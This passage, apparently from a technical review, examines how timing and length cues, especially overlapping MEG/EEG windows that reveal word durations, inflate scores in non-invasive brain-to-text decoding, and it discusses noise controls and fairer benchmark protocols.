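The check also shows how much a cue to the sentence could raise the score. If sentence duration identified the sentence perfectly, it would narrow the candidates in the same way and double the score, even if the network extracted no more information from the brain. Windows of equal length prevent this as long as the network handles each window separately.

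### Pooling the windows of one sentence

Separate handling also wastes information. A listener who hears a twelve-word sentence produces twelve windows, and although each may be ambiguous, together they may point to one sentence. Xinyu Zhang and colleagues combine them with a method they call Group Context Bias, which adjusts the scores after training. It takes the set $G$ of windows from one person's hearing of one sentence and proceeds in four steps:

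1. For each window $b$ in $G$, find the threshold $\tau_b$ that 95% of the candidates score below. Keep the candidates above it, about 74 of the 1,464, and record how far each one exceeds the threshold: $e_{b,j} = L_{b,j} - \tau_b$.
2. For each candidate sentence $s$, collect these excesses from all the windows in $G$ and average the three largest.
3. Correct for the number of candidates $n_s$ in the sentence, using its square root. The result is the sentence's support, $U_G(s)$.
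4. Select the three sentences with the most support and add a bonus of $0.7 \times U_G(s)$ to the scores of all their candidates.

With the correction written as a division, the support and the new scores for candidates in the selected sentences are

$$U_G(s) = \frac{\text{mean of the three largest } e_{b,j} \text{ in } s}{\sqrt{n_s}}, \qquad L'_{b,j} = L_{b,j} + 0.7\,U_G(s)$$

All candidates in a sentence receive the same bonus, so the method can only move whole sentences up, not reorder the candidates within them. It also has to identify the right sentence from the scores, whereas the researchers supplied it in the check above.

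Pooling raised R@1 from 44.4% to 52.1% on Gwilliams and from 21.7% to 28.6% on MOUS. Several controls suggest that the gain comes from combining real evidence. When each window was its own group, the method did slightly worse than no adjustment. With noise, the score stayed at chance. As the MEG was blended with more signal from other sentences' recordings, the gain shrank to zero. On the EEG data, where the evidence was already weak, pooling lowered R@1 from 0.72% to 0.21%.

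### How sentence size gets back in

Step 3 divides by the square root of the number of candidates because a longer sentence has more candidates, and so more chances of a few high scores. If the three largest excesses average 4 for a sentence with 4 candidates and 6 for a sentence with 16, the longer sentence has more support before the correction. Dividing by the square roots, 2 and 4, gives supports of 2 and 1.5, so the shorter sentence then has more.

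When Xinyu Zhang and colleagues left out this correction, R@1 rose from 52.1% to 71.2%. They attribute the increase to sentence length and exclude the result from their comparison of valid methods.

A model can raise its score by preferring long sentences, because they supply more of the queries. A 24-word sentence is the correct answer for twice as many windows as a 12-word one. If the recording could match either sentence, a model that chooses the longer one will be right more often.

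But length may not explain the whole jump. For a sentence with 12 candidates, the correction divides the support by about 3.5, so removing it also makes the bonus about 3.5 times as large. When the team kept the correction but raised the multiplier from 0.7 to 2.2 on validation data, the gain from pooling grew from 9.3 to 15.3 points. Without the correction, the gain on the test data was 27 points. The datasets differ, but a stronger bonus probably accounts for part of the increase. The team also reports only a modest correlation, 0.27, between the inflation and sentence size.

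A noise control would probably miss this cue. With noise as input, a model that prefers long sentences would pick the right sentence more often, but it would then have to guess among more candidate windows within that sentence. The two effects cancel, so R@1 stays at chance. The preference raises R@1 only if the model can already tell the windows of a sentence apart, as this one can.

Grouping also makes the sentence's word count available again. There is one window per word, so a group of twelve windows comes from a sentence of about twelve words. Group Context Bias does not compare the number of windows with the candidate sentences' word counts, but a method that did could narrow the candidates, even though every window lasts exactly three seconds.

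### Why longer windows score higher

Three seconds is a choice, and other durations remove the length cue just as well. Semenkov and colleagues trained separate models on windows of five durations, always with the same 991 starting points as candidates. Chance for R@1 was therefore 0.10% throughout, yet the scores differed greatly:

| Window | R@1 | R@10 | R@1 predicted from duration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
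| 1.5 seconds | 14.37% | 41.00% | (starting point) |
| 2.25 seconds | 28.03% | 59.52% | 27% |
| 3 seconds | 39.94% | 70.84% | 41% |
| 4 seconds | 52.66% | 80.31% | 58% |
| 5 seconds | 62.20% | 86.33% | 72% |

The rise cannot come from a length cue, because all windows within a row are the same length. Longer windows are easier to recognise because they contain more speech and more of the brain's response to it.

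The last column is a rough estimate of how much this should help, assuming that every second of MEG adds the same amount of evidence and that errors in different seconds are independent. The right candidate's average lead then grows in proportion to duration, and the random variation in the scores grows with the square root of duration, so the ratio of lead to variation also grows with the square root. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 1.5-second result is enough to predict the others.

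The prediction is close for windows of up to three seconds and too high for longer ones. One likely reason is that neighbouring candidates, which mostly start a second apart, share more of their audio as windows get longer, from a third at 1.5 seconds to four-fifths at 5 seconds. This makes them harder to distinguish.

Under these assumptions, a model that extracts no more from each second of brain activity can still improve from 14% to more than 60%. A higher score with longer windows is therefore not evidence of a better decoder. It also doesn't show that the brain signal alone is responsible, because Semenkov and colleagues lengthened the MEG and the audio together, and the longer audio segments may also have been easier to tell apart.

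Comparisons between papers need care even when every recording lasts three seconds. Semenkov and colleagues decline to rank their 39.75% against the two other teams' results. Their candidate pool was smaller, which makes the task easier. But they cut their windows at regular intervals, whereas the other teams placed a word onset at the same point in every window, which may give a network a consistent timing cue. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) likewise interprets each score within its own test conditions instead of pooling results across studies.

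## Word length revealed by overlapping windows

When a network processes each brain recording window separately, using windows of equal length hides the length of the word. In an experiment described in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026), participants saw each word for 0.5 to 0.9 seconds, depending on its length, but the researchers gave the model the same amount of EEG for every word. They note that varying the amount could have let the model learn from a signal that does not come from the brain.

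This precaution can fail when a network receives several windows at once. Windows cut from one continuous recording often overlap, and the overlap reveals how much time passed between one word and the next. This happens in a method that many later brain-to-text systems have adopted.

### Decoding all the words of a sentence together

d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, trained networks to identify words from MEG or EEG. They used nine datasets, in which 723 people listened to or read about five million words of English, French or Dutch. Their method has the design introduced with the word-count cue, in which a convolutional network turns each word's window into an embedding and a transformer then processes all the embeddings of a sentence together. Every window starts at the onset of its word and lasts three seconds,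 which is 150 samples per sensor at 50 samples per second. To name a word, the system compares the transformer's output with the embeddings of the candidate words and chooses the closest. The candidate embeddings come from T5, a language model, and represent each word without its sentence.

The transformer was untrained at the start, so it had no prior knowledge of language. The team also split the data by stimulus identity, so the network could not memorise test sentences.

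D'Ascoli and colleagues use balanced top-10 accuracy over the 250 most frequent words as their main score, where chance is 4%. Accuracy reached 37% on the best dataset. On average, adding the transformer raised accuracy by 50% over the convolutional network alone. They attributed this gain to the surrounding context, which is plausible because a word is easier to guess when its neighbours are known. They also noted that the method requires knowing when each word was presented.

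### How the overlap reveals the time between words

If one word begins 0.3 seconds after another, its window starts 15 samples later, so the last 135 samples of the first window are the same as the first 135 samples of the second. Sliding one window along the other until the shared samples match gives the time between the starts of the two words.

Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, express this as a least-squares problem. Write $a_c(t)$ and $b_c(t)$ for sample $t$ from sensor $c$ in the first and second windows. The number of samples between the two onsets is then the shift $s$ that makes this total smallest:

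$$E(s) = \sum_{t,\,c} \left( b_c(t) - a_c(t+s) \right)^2$$

For each shift $s$, $E(s)$ is the sum of squared differences between aligned samples. When $s$ equals the true interval, the shared samples match, so $E(s)$ is zero.

Suppose a single sensor records the values 2, 7, 1, 8, 3, 5, 9, and each window has five samples. The first word's window contains 2, 7, 1, 8, 3. The next word begins two samples later, so its window contains 1, 8, 3, 5, 9.

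| Shift | First window | Second window | Sum of squared differences |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 0 | 2, 7, 1, 8, 3 | 1, 8, 3, 5, 9 | 51 |
| 1 | 7, 1, 8, 3 | 1, 8, 3, 5 | 114 |
| 2 | 1, 8, 3 | 1, 8, 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8, 3 | 1, 8 | 74 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Only a shift of two samples, the true interval, gives an exact match. With so few values, a wrong shift could also match by accident, but that is very unlikely in the recordings Jayalath and Parker Jones used, where neighbouring windows share about 136 samples on each of 306 sensors.

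The match in real data is slightly less exact because the method subtracts the average of each window's first half second from that window. This shifts all of a sensor's values in that window up or down by the same amount, but the peaks and troughs still line up.

A network does not need to do this calculation explicitly. The convolutional network could encode where a distinctive peak falls in each window. If the peak comes 1.2 seconds into one window and 0.9 seconds into the next, the transformer can compare the two positions to find that the windows start 0.3 seconds apart.

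In natural speech, this interval is close to the duration of the first word. Jayalath and Parker Jones found that 99.9996% of neighbouring windows overlapped and shared 90.6% of their samples on average, which corresponds to a mean interval of about 0.28 seconds. Across 122,120 pairs of words, the interval correlated with the duration of the first word at 0.90. Pauses between words are one reason the correlation is not perfect.

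A word's duration narrows down which word it could be, since "the" usually takes much less time to say than "remarkable". D'Ascoli and colleagues could predict the length of common English words from the words' T5 embeddings with a correlation of 0.71, so a network can use duration alone to predict an embedding near those of words of about that length. They also found that in almost all datasets, wrong answers had the same number of letters as the true word more often than chance. A timing cue would produce similar errors, although they took the result as a sign that the network captured perceptual features.

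### Replacing the brain recording with a synthetic signal

To find out how much of the gain depends on brain activity, Jayalath and Parker Jones trained versions of the decoder on MEG from one person who listened to about 80 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and unconnected sentences. They tested these versions on sessions and speech absent from training. The candidates were the 50 most frequent words, and the score was balanced accuracy for the top choice, so chance was 2%.

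They then replaced the MEG with a synthetic signal made of smooth pulses at random times, about three per second. The pulses are unrelated to the words. For each sentence, they generated one continuous signal and cut windows from it at the true word onsets, so the windows overlap exactly as they do with MEG. During training, they generated a new signal each time a sentence appeared, so the network could not memorise the signals.

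In a second version, they generated a separate signal for each window, so that neighbouring windows shared no samples. In a third, they gave the transformer no signal, only the time from each word to the next.

| Input | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|
| MEG, joint decoding | 22.3% |
| MEG, isolated decoding | 9.5% |
| Synthetic signal with overlapping windows | 22.0% |
| Time between words only | 22.9% |
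| Separate synthetic signal for each window | 5.8% |
| Chance | 2.0% |

Joint decoding more than doubled the MEG score, but the synthetic signal did almost as well without any brain activity, so the time between words was enough to reach nearly the same score. Jayalath and Parker Jones repeated the comparison on two other sets of MEG recordings, from people listening to Sherlock Holmes stories in English and to *The Little Prince* in French, and the synthetic signal again matched MEG.

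By the first section's formula for length cues, a score of 22.9% equals that from sorting the 50 words perfectly into about 11 groups and guessing within each. The transformer receives all the intervals in a sentence, so its score includes any gain from the rhythm of the surrounding words.

The scores also suggest that the joint decoder made little use of the brain activity. Isolated decoding shows that the MEG contains some information about the words. A decoder that combined this information with timing should do better than one with only timing, but joint decoding of MEG scored slightly worse. This fits the finding by Hermann and colleagues that networks can neglect a useful feature when another is easier to extract.

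### Why separate signals still beat chance

When each window had its own synthetic signal, with no brain activity and no samples shared between windows, the decoder scored 5.8%, almost three times chance. Jayalath and Parker Jones do not explain why the score was above chance, so the following explanation is an inference.

Word frequency can't be the reason, because the score is balanced accuracy. Sentence structure is the more likely source. With MEG, isolated decoding means that the network processes each window alone. With the synthetic signal, the researchers made the windows unrelated, but the transformer apparently still received all the windows of a sentence together, so it could use the cues described earlier, the sentence's word count and each word's place in the sentence. By the same calculation as above, 5.8% is equivalent to about three groups of words, so roughly distinguishing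 the beginning, middle and end of a sentence might be enough.

For isolated decoding of MEG, subtracting 5.8% from 9.5% would underestimate the contribution of brain activity, because the isolated decoder doesn't receive the rest of the sentence. Its baseline is the 2% chance level, which leaves a gap of 7.5 points.

### Signs that the MEG decoder follows duration

The synthetic signal shows that timing is enough to reach 22%, but the network trained on MEG could have reached that level in another way. Jayalath and Parker Jones therefore examined the network's predictions.

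They first compared words that always take about the same time to say with words whose duration varies. The joint decoder was much more accurate on words with consistent durations. The isolated decoder showed this pattern only weakly.

The researchers then compared different occurrences of the same word, since a speaker may say "and" quickly in one sentence and slowly in another. A decoder that follows duration should favour short words in the first case and longer ones in the second. The researchers measured how far the typical durations of each decoder's ten best guesses were from the duration of the word being decoded, then replaced that duration with one from another occurrence of the same word. The difference grew much more for the joint decoder than for the isolated one, so the joint decoder's guesses depended on how long the speaker took to say the word on that occasion.

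In another test, on recordings from 32 other people, the decoder trained on one person's MEG did about as well as the decoder trained on synthetic signals. Brain signals differ considerably between people, while word timing is available in the same form for every listener. A decoder that relied on one person's responses would therefore probably have done much worse.

Finally, the researchers rebuilt sentences from windows recorded at different times. The words and their order stayed the same, but neighbouring windows no longer shared samples. The joint decoder's accuracy fell sharply. The unfamiliar input may explain part of the drop, but retraining the decoder on such sentences did not restore its advantage over isolated decoding.

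### The same cue with ordinary noise

In November 2026, Chao Zhang and colleagues reported the same cue in their own experiments. They tested both the design of d'Ascoli and colleagues and a newer network, MEG-XL, using windows from 0.5 seconds before each word onset to 2.5 seconds after it. For the noise condition, they replaced each continuous recording with filtered Gaussian noise and kept the true word onsets.

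Balanced top-10 accuracy was 63.7% with brain recordings and 63.2% with noise. The team does not say which vocabulary these scores used, but they probably come from its 50-word test, where chance is 20%.

Jayalath and Parker Jones used pulses because they expected plain Gaussian noise to give the convolutional network little structure to encode. Chao Zhang and colleagues showed that the effect does not depend on specially designed pulses.

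Chao Zhang and colleagues also tested duration directly. They filled each window with a single number, the duration of its word, repeated for every sensor and sample. For comparison, they filled all windows with the same fixed value. The scores are averages over the two networks:

| Content of each window | 50 words | 250 words |
|---|---:|---:|
| Duration of the word | 60.9% | 29.8% |
| Same value in all windows | 21.6% | 4.4% |
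| Chance | 20% | 4% |

Duration alone thus gave nearly the same accuracy in the 50-word test as the 63% from full recordings or noise.

The model scores near chance when every window contains the same fixed value, even though the sentence still has the same number of windows. This seems to conflict with the team's evidence that word count is a strong cue. A possible explanation is that a transformer combines windows by taking weighted averages, and the average of identical inputs is the same whether there are three or thirty. In the design of d'Ascoli and colleagues, the position codes normally affect only the weights, so they don't change this average. The model may therefore be unable to detect word count from identical windows, even if it can from varied ones. If so, the fixed-value test is a good control for duration, but it underestimates how much a model can learn from the structure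 of the sentence.

### Shifting the windows at random

Another way to test the cue is to make the overlap unreliable while leaving the signal unchanged. Chao Zhang and colleagues moved the start of each window by a random amount of up to 0.2, 0.5 or 2 seconds in either direction. If two words begin 0.3 seconds apart and each window can move by up to 0.2 seconds, the apparent interval can range from −0.1 to 0.7 seconds. With shifts of up to 2 seconds, it can range from −3.7 to 4.3 seconds, which is too wide to reveal much about the word.

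Accuracy fell markedly as the shifts grew, for both noise and brain recordings. The noise windows contained no information about the words except their timing, so the drop with noise must come from losing that timing information.

The drop with brain recordings is harder to interpret because a random shift also moves the brain's response to different places in the window, which makes it harder to recognise. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* reports that random shifts of up to 0.1 seconds, meant to enrich the training data, did not help. One of the paper's two possible explanations is that the useful activity occurs at a fixed delay after the word appears, so shifting the windows smears it. A decoder that used only brain activity could therefore also do worse when its windows move.

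### Reading at a constant pace

If the gain from joint decoding comes from timing, it should disappear when every word takes the same time. Jayalath and Parker Jones note that two of the nine datasets used by d'Ascoli and colleagues meet this condition, and that these are the only two in which joint decoding did not help.

In both datasets, participants read sentences one word at a time on a screen. One contains MEG from people reading *The Little Prince* in French, with a new word every 300 milliseconds, so at 50 samples per second, neighbouring windows are 15 samples apart whatever the word. The other, known as Nieuwland, contains EEG from people reading English.

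If two of the nine datasets had failed to show a gain at random, the probability that they would be the two with constant timing is 1 in 36. But only three of the datasets involve reading, including these two. If joint decoding fails to produce a gain on two of those three for some other reason related to reading, the probability rises to 1 in 3.

The third reading dataset can help to separate these explanations. It is part of MOUS, which also supplied recordings for the audio-matching tests in the previous section. According to Schoffelen, Oostenveld and colleagues (2019), in *A 204-subject multimodal neuroimaging dataset to study language processing*, the time on screen depended on the number of letters:

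$$\text{time for a word} = \frac{\text{letters in the word}}{\text{letters in the sentence}} \times (\text{audio duration} + 2000 - 150 \times \text{number of words})$$

For example, if a sentence of ten words and 50 letters takes 3,500 ms to say, the term in brackets is 4,000 ms, or 80 ms per letter. An eight-letter word therefore stays on screen for 640 ms. A three-letter word would get 240 ms, but the experiment set a minimum of 300 ms. A blank screen followed every word for 300 ms.

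Word timing therefore varies with spelling in this dataset, and joint decoding should help. It did in the original results, as Jayalath and Parker Jones describe them. A later comparison found otherwise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HDND*, ran the isolated and joint networks on nine sets of recordings, six of which the original study had also used. The scores are balanced top-10 accuracy over 250 words or other text units:

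| Recordings | Isolated | Joint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Armeni, listening in English | 16.8% | 38.1% |
| Broderick, listening in English | 7.1% | 16.2% |
| Gwilliams, listening in English | 9.3% | 16.8% |
| MOUS, listening in Dutch | 9.4% | 14.2% |
| ChineseEEG2.0, listening in Mandarin | 21.5% | 25.8% |
| LPPHK, listening in Cantonese | 6.1% | 11.7% |
| ChineseEEG2.0, reading aloud in Mandarin | 17.7% | 19.2% |
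| MOUS, reading with variable timing | 25.6% | 24.7% |
| Nieuwland, reading with constant timing | 21.3% | 15.3% |

Joint decoding raised the score in all six listening sets and lowered it when word timing was constant, as the timing explanation predicts. But it also slightly lowered the score for MOUS readers, whose word timing varied.

The minimum display time may be responsible. The average display time was only 351 milliseconds, so many words must have been at or near the 300-millisecond minimum. The most frequent words tend to be short, so many of the 250 candidates probably had the same timing. Joint decoding may also be less useful for reading in general. Until someone separates these possibilities, the reading datasets are weaker evidence for the timing explanation than the original pattern suggests. The synthetic-signal and duration-only tests do not depend on them.

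The cue also makes it harder to judge later improvements. HDND adds processing to the joint decoder and raises its score on the Armeni recordings from 38.1% to 47.2%. Both versions receive the same overlapping windows. Li, Chen and colleagues shuffle or remove some of the network's internal features as controls, but they do not report a test that replaces the recordings with noise, so their comparison can't show how much of either score requires brain activity.

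### Intervals between keystrokes

Overlapping windows do not always reveal useful information. *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025) describes Brain2Qwerty, which uses MEG or EEG to decode the sentences people type. Its windows follow the keystrokes, and it processes them together, so it could in principle learn from the time between keystrokes.

Jayalath and Parker Jones repeated their synthetic-signal test on this system. Balanced accuracy for characters was 34.9% with MEG and 6.8% with the synthetic signal, while chance was 3.45% (1 in 29). Balancing matters because *Brain-to-Text Decoding* reports a correlation of 0.85 between how often a character occurs and how accurately the system decodes it.

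The synthetic signal scored 6.8%, about twice chance, so the windows may contain some timing information. But by the earlier calculation, that score is equivalent to sorting the 29 characters into only two groups. Keystroke timing is probably a poor guide to the character because it also depends on the typist's speed and the distance between keys.

The result rules out timing as the main source of Brain2Qwerty's score, but it does not show how much of the score comes from language. The synthetic signal removes both the brain activity that controls finger movements during typing and any activity related to words.

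## Decoding words without the timing cue

Researchers have proposed two ways to stop overlapping windows from revealing word length. Jayalath and Parker Jones keep the known word onsets but decode each window alone, while Chao Zhang and colleagues withhold the onsets.

### Averaging responses and adding a language model

Jayalath and Parker Jones call their system SimpleB2T, short for "simple brain-to-text". It keeps the design of the joint decoder's convolutional network but replaces the transformer with a few layers that process one window at a time. This cuts the model from about 200 million parameters to about 20 million. The system still compares its output with the T5 embeddings of the candidate words.

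One response to a word is very noisy, so SimpleB2T combines several responses from occasions when the listener heard the same word. It scales each predicted embedding $z_j$ to length 1 and averages them:

$$m = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} z_j, \qquad r = \lVert m \rVert, \qquad A(w) = \frac{1 + 2r}{T}\cdot\frac{m \cdot e_w}{r}$$

Here $k$ is the number of responses, $e_w$ is the embedding of candidate word $w$, and $T$ is a constant chosen on validation data. The last fraction is the similarity between the averaged prediction and the candidate. The length $r$ measures how well the responses agree. It is 1 when they all point in the same direction, which makes the similarity count three times, and close to 0 when they scatter evenly, which makes it count about once.

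A language model, Qwen3-8B, then judges which word sequences are plausible. The total score of a candidate sentence $y$ with words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is

$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i(w_i) + \lambda \log p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the language model gives the sentence after a prompt about a patient making a short request to hospital staff. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 when there are five responses per word. SimpleB2T builds the sentence word by word. At each step it extends the 50 best partial sentences with every word in a 92-word vocabulary, and it stops at the known number of words.

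### Results on 100 patient requests

The main test consists of 100 short requests, such as "Can you help me?", which the researchers wrote with help from GPT-6 Astra. They assembled the brain data for each request from windows recorded while one person listened to stories and other speech. Each word position has five windows from separate occurrences of that word, all from sessions held out of training. These are the word error rates:

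| Brain input | Language model | Word error rate |
|---|---|---:|
| None | Yes | 73.8% |
| MEG, five responses per word | No | 74.3% |
| MEG, five responses per word | Yes | 36.6% |
| Shuffled MEG predictions | Yes | 88.3% |
| Gaussian noise | Yes | 97.1% |

The decoder and the language model each make about three errors for every four words, but together they make half as many. For a test sentence that begins "Can you open the", the language model can help by narrowing the next word to a few options, including "door" and "window", which both occur in the test. The decoder then only has to use the brain signal to choose among them.

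In earlier experiments, sentence length also raised scores by narrowing the candidates, but here the language-model baseline measures the effect of narrowing alone. The baseline has the same prompt, vocabulary and word count as the full system, so none of these can explain the drop from 73.8% to 36.6%.

For the shuffled control, the researchers assigned the network's predictions to the wrong words. The poor result shows that the system needs the brain response to the right word, not just realistic brain data. Both controls did worse than the language model alone because the formula gives the brain score weight even when that score is meaningless. Noise may have done worst because the network produces similar outputs for all noise inputs. The five predictions would then agree, and the formula would treat their agreement as strong evidence.

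A second set of 100 sentences was harder for the language model, which had an error rate of 91.8% on its own. SimpleB2T's error rate was 44.8%, so the improvement does not depend on requests that are easy to guess. When the researchers replaced the prompt's description of the patient with the single word "Sentence:", the error rate on the main set rose from 36.6% to 55.2%.

### Why averaging can also strengthen the timing cue

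With one response per word, SimpleB2T's error rate was 65.6%, so most of its advantage over the language model comes from averaging. Averaging had also helped the joint decoder in the original study, where d'Ascoli and colleagues reached almost 80% top-10 accuracy on one dataset by averaging eight predictions for the same word. They took this as a sign that noise in the recordings was limiting performance.

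Jayalath and Parker Jones offer another explanation. If a decoder relies on duration, averaging several occurrences of a word makes the shortcut more accurate because it gives a better estimate of the word's typical duration.

Another result from d'Ascoli and colleagues fits this explanation, although neither team makes the connection. Accuracy rose much faster when they averaged one person's responses to a word in different contexts than when they averaged different people's responses in the same context. Adding contexts provides new timing information, but adding listeners doesn't, because everyone who hears the same audio hears the word for the same length of time. However, averaging over contexts also cancels the brain's responses to neighbouring words, so the result doesn't prove the explanation.

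Averaging responses did not help the joint decoder on the 100 patient requests. With the language model added, its error rate was 77.3% for one response and 79.4% for five, both worse than the language model alone. The windows came from separate recordings, so they lacked the overlap the decoder had learned to rely on. Retraining it on sentences without overlap left the error rate at 79.2%.

This comparison does not rule out a benefit from joint decoding. Assembling a sentence from separate recordings also removes any real brain activity that carries over from one word to the next, which a joint decoder might use. Jayalath and Parker Jones accept that joint decoding could help if the words were far enough apart that their windows did not overlap.

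### How far SimpleB2T is from a working device

The listener heard every word. Imagined words are harder to decode because the responses are weaker and difficult to align. The network also trained on about 66 hours of recordings from this one person. The researchers gave the system the onset of each word and the number of words in the sentence, and every test sentence used only words from the 92-word vocabulary. They also used the correct word to group the five responses. A user would have to repeat each word to provide the same information.

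Each three-second window also contains responses to the words that followed in the original recording. Those words could help identify the target, so the researchers measured how well a language model could predict each target from them. When they compared easy and hard cases of the same word, the brain decoder got 27.1% right in the easy cases and 24.0% in the hard ones. Adding the language model made the two scores almost equal. Neighbouring words therefore seem to have contributed little.

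Jayalath and Parker Jones compare their 36.6% error rate with the median of 25.6% that Moses and colleagues reported in 2021 for a paralysed man with a surgical implant. That system had a 50-word vocabulary and decoded attempted speech, one attempt at a time. The rates are close, but the implant worked for someone trying to communicate, whereas SimpleB2T has only decoded heard words rearranged into new sentences.

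### Windows on a fixed grid

The protocol of Chao Zhang and colleagues cuts the recording into three-second windows that start every 1.5 seconds, regardless of word onsets. The correct answer for each window is the word at its centre. Neighbouring windows always share half their samples, so the overlap does not depend on word length. Networks that process several windows together receive a fixed number of embeddings, which hides the sentence's word count.

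For sentence decoding, the protocol divides the recording into ten-second segments. The network must transcribe every phoneme in a segment, which may contain several sentences or none. Since every segment has the same length, the network cannot infer a sentence's duration from position codes.

The researchers tested existing networks on brain recordings and matching Gaussian noise. For words, brain recordings had a measurable but limited advantage over noise on LibriBrain, the collection that includes the listener used for SimpleB2T. On the Gwilliams MEG and Broderick EEG recordings, brain data and noise scored about the same. For sentences, brain recordings did not consistently beat noise on any dataset.

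The grid may leave one small timing cue because the protocol drops windows with no word at their centre. Two neighbouring windows in a sequence can therefore start three seconds or more apart and share no samples, which reveals a pause. The noise runs contain the same gaps, so the comparison with noise accounts for this cue.

More important, the grid makes the task harder in ways unrelated to the cue. In the LibriBrain recordings, a new word starts about every 0.28 seconds, so a window every 1.5 seconds covers at most about one word in five. If the team also trained on the grid, the networks had far fewer examples than with onset-based windows. Short words are covered least often, since a word lasting 0.1 seconds has a 1 in 15 chance of falling at the centre of a window, compared with 1 in 3 for a word lasting 0.5 seconds. The onset also falls at a slightly different place in each window,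 which blurs the brain's response. Low scores on the grid therefore do not show that the recordings contain no information about words.

The sentence result has a similar weakness. The protocol discards segments with sentences from more than one of the training, validation and test sets. If the team kept its random assignment of 80% of sentences to training and 10% each to validation and testing, a three-sentence segment would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling entirely in the test set. The remaining test segments could be few and unusual, and the paper does not report their number.

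### How well brain recordings reveal word onsets

Chao Zhang and colleagues withhold the onsets because a device would have to find them in the brain signal. They tested how well two networks could do this. The networks estimated the probability of an onset at 50 evenly spaced points per second, and a detection counted as correct if it was within 50 milliseconds of a real onset.

Averaged over both networks and two datasets, recall, the share of real onsets that a detector finds, was 60.9%. Specificity, normally the share of moments without an onset that a detector correctly leaves unmarked, was 42.9%. A detector that marked 57% of all moments at random would have 57% recall and 43% specificity. The trained networks' recall was only about four points higher at almost the same specificity, though the matching rule makes the exact chance level uncertain.

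Sentence onsets were easier to detect, with a recall of 51.2% and a specificity of 82.8%. A random detector with the same specificity would find only about 17% of them. This is still far from accurate enough, since the phoneme error rate was above 0.8 even when the researchers simulated a detector with 90% recall and 90% specificity. Landau and colleagues don't need word onsets because they decode the meaning of a whole sentence, but their method still takes a recording of one sentence as input.

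The difficulty comes at least partly from recording outside the head. *Brain Treebank* (2024), a collection of recordings from electrodes inside the skull, reports that even a linear model can detect word onsets from a quarter of a second of activity. That test was easier than searching through continuous speech because it only compared selected moments, but it shows that electrodes inside the skull record a clear response to word onsets.

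### Whether a decoder may use timing

Both teams agree that the joint decoder's high score is poor evidence that it reads words from the brain, but they disagree about how much timing information a fair test may provide.

Jayalath and Parker Jones define the task with word onsets known. A system can find words and identify them with separate components. In the implant of Moses and colleagues, one model detected when the user tried to speak and another classified the word. A test can provide a word's onset without revealing the word, as long as the decoder cannot measure the interval to the next onset.

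The two researchers and the team both object to the source of the timing information. In these experiments, it comes from a transcript aligned with the audio, and anyone who has that transcript already has the words. Duration itself is a real property of speech, and Chao Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is useful for decoding language. If a device could measure word durations from brain activity, there would be no reason to ignore them.

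D'Ascoli and colleagues similarly argued that matching brain recordings to audio has limited practical relevance because it needs the true speech segments at test time. Their own method needs the true word onsets, which also come from the speech.

In their survey of the field, Yang and colleagues recommend asking what information made each result possible. By that standard, known word onsets are acceptable when testing a device that would get them from another source. Using the intervals between words in natural speech is harder to defend, because no existing device can supply them without access to the speech.

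A device could get the onsets from its user. Jayalath and Parker Jones suggest an interface in which the user attempts one word at a time. With silence around each attempt, the device would only have to distinguish speech from silence, which is much easier than finding word boundaries in continuous speech. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning entry in a 2025 competition on heard speech detected speech with an F1-macro of 95.6%. This metric balances missed detections against false ones and gives speech and silence equal weight. Users could also repeat a word so that the device can average several responses.

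In such an interface, the interval between words would depend mostly on the user's pace, so it would reveal little about the word. This supports SimpleB2T's design, which keeps the onsets and hides the intervals. But the interface is still a proposal. SimpleB2T was trained on continuous speech, and a word surrounded by silence would produce a three-second recording different from those in training. Attempted or imagined words may also produce different brain activity from heard ones.

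### Strong audio matching and weak word decoding from the same recordings

The Gwilliams recordings gave almost no advantage over noise for words on the grid, yet Xinyu Zhang and colleagues matched the same dataset to audio with an R@1 of 44.4%. The tests differ in several ways:

| | Matching to audio | Identifying words on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The sound of all three seconds | The word at the centre |
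| Window | Placed relative to a word onset | Starts every 1.5 seconds |
| Candidates | 1,464 audio segments | 50 or 250 words |
| Chance | 0.068% for the top choice | 20% or 4% for the top ten |

No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so the explanation that follows is an inference.

The most important difference is probably what the network has to identify. A network that matches audio can use every pause and change in loudness over three seconds. A network that decodes words must identify a single word, which typically lasts about a tenth of that time, and ignore the response to the rest of the speech. Many of the features that make a stretch of audio recognisable are little help in identifying the word at its centre.

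The two tests also use different kinds of candidates. An audio candidate is the exact sound that the person heard, while a word candidate has to represent every occurrence of the word, however fast the speaker said it and whatever came before it. So the network must learn what the brain's responses to all those occurrences have in common. The number of candidates cannot explain the gap, because the audio test has far more of them.

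Semenkov and colleagues also placed windows at regular intervals and still matched the Gwilliams recordings to audio far above chance, so regular spacing alone does not prevent success. But their audio and MEG windows covered the same moments, so the network could compare them step by step. On the word grid, the network is not given the exact point in the window where the word begins.

Knowing word onsets seems to help decode words. In the comparison by Li, Chen and colleagues, isolated decoding of the Gwilliams recordings scored more than twice chance. That study used a different network and test, but its result suggests the recordings contain a weak word signal that the grid makes harder to detect. One could test this directly by training one network on the same grid windows to identify either the audio or the central word, then repeating the word test with the onsets restored.

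### Replies and changes to benchmarks

D'Ascoli and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Jayalath and Parker Jones thank Stéphane d'Ascoli for corresponding with them and checking a draft, though he may not agree with their conclusions. They report that a newer version of Brain2Qwerty, from a team that includes d'Ascoli, no longer needs windows aligned to keystrokes.

The criticism also applies to the critics' earlier work. In *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath, Landau and Parker Jones (2025) used the same kind of transformer over windows that start at word onsets.

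Jayalath and Parker Jones helped to organise the 2026 PNPL competition, which was designed before they published the timing result. The task is to identify words from LibriBrain100 recordings. In the single-listener track, the model to beat is the joint decoder of d'Ascoli and colleagues. Mantegna and colleagues report that its balanced top-10 accuracy is 73.23% over 50 words, where chance is 20%. They do not report a score for noise with the same word timing.

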